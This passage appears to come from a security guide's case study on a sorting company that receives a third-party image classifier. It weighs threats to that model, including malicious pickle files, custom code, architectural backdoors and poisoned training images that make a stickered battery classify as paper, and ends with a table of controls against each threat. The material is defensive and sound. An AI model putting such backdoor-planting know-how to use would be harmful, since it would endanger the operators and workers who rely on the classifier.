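The company's sorting machines need an ONNX file, so the team exports a new one from the trusted network. The team also compares the new graph with the one it received. An unexplained extra path in the received graph would be a reason to distrust the group's weights too, even though the new file doesn't contain that path.

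The remaining danger is poisoned weights. The group may have trained the model on public pictures that someone had altered to make it classify a battery with a certain sticker as paper. The signature, the isolated machine and the trusted architecture would not prevent this error. Retraining from scratch on clean pictures would, but the company may not have enough of them. A separate metal detector would be cheaper and would catch the battery regardless of the classifier's output.

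Before deployment, the team signs the new ONNX file with its own key and sets the sorting machines to accept only files signed with that key. An attacker would then have to obtain the key or change the machines to swap the file unnoticed.

The table compares the controls against the four threats in this case.

| Control | Malicious pickle | Malicious custom code | Architectural backdoor | Poisoned weights |
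|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact revision and recorded hashes | Block a later swap, but not a file that was bad from the start | Same | Same | Same |
| Publisher's signature on the whole folder | Blocks changes by others, but not by the publisher | Same | Same | Same, and an honest publisher may not know about the poisoning |
| Scanner | Catches many attacks and misses some | Little help | At most a reason to look closer | No help |
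| Weights-only loader | Blocks calls outside its allowlist, unless the loader has a flaw | No help | No help | No help |
| Isolation at load time | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | No help | No help |
| Trusted architecture code | No help | Makes the custom code unnecessary | Removes it | No help |
| Comparison with a trusted graph | No help | No help | Can reveal it | No help |
| Retraining from scratch on clean data | Avoids it, if nobody loads the checkpoint | No help if the team keeps the code | No help if the team keeps the architecture | Removes the backdoor |
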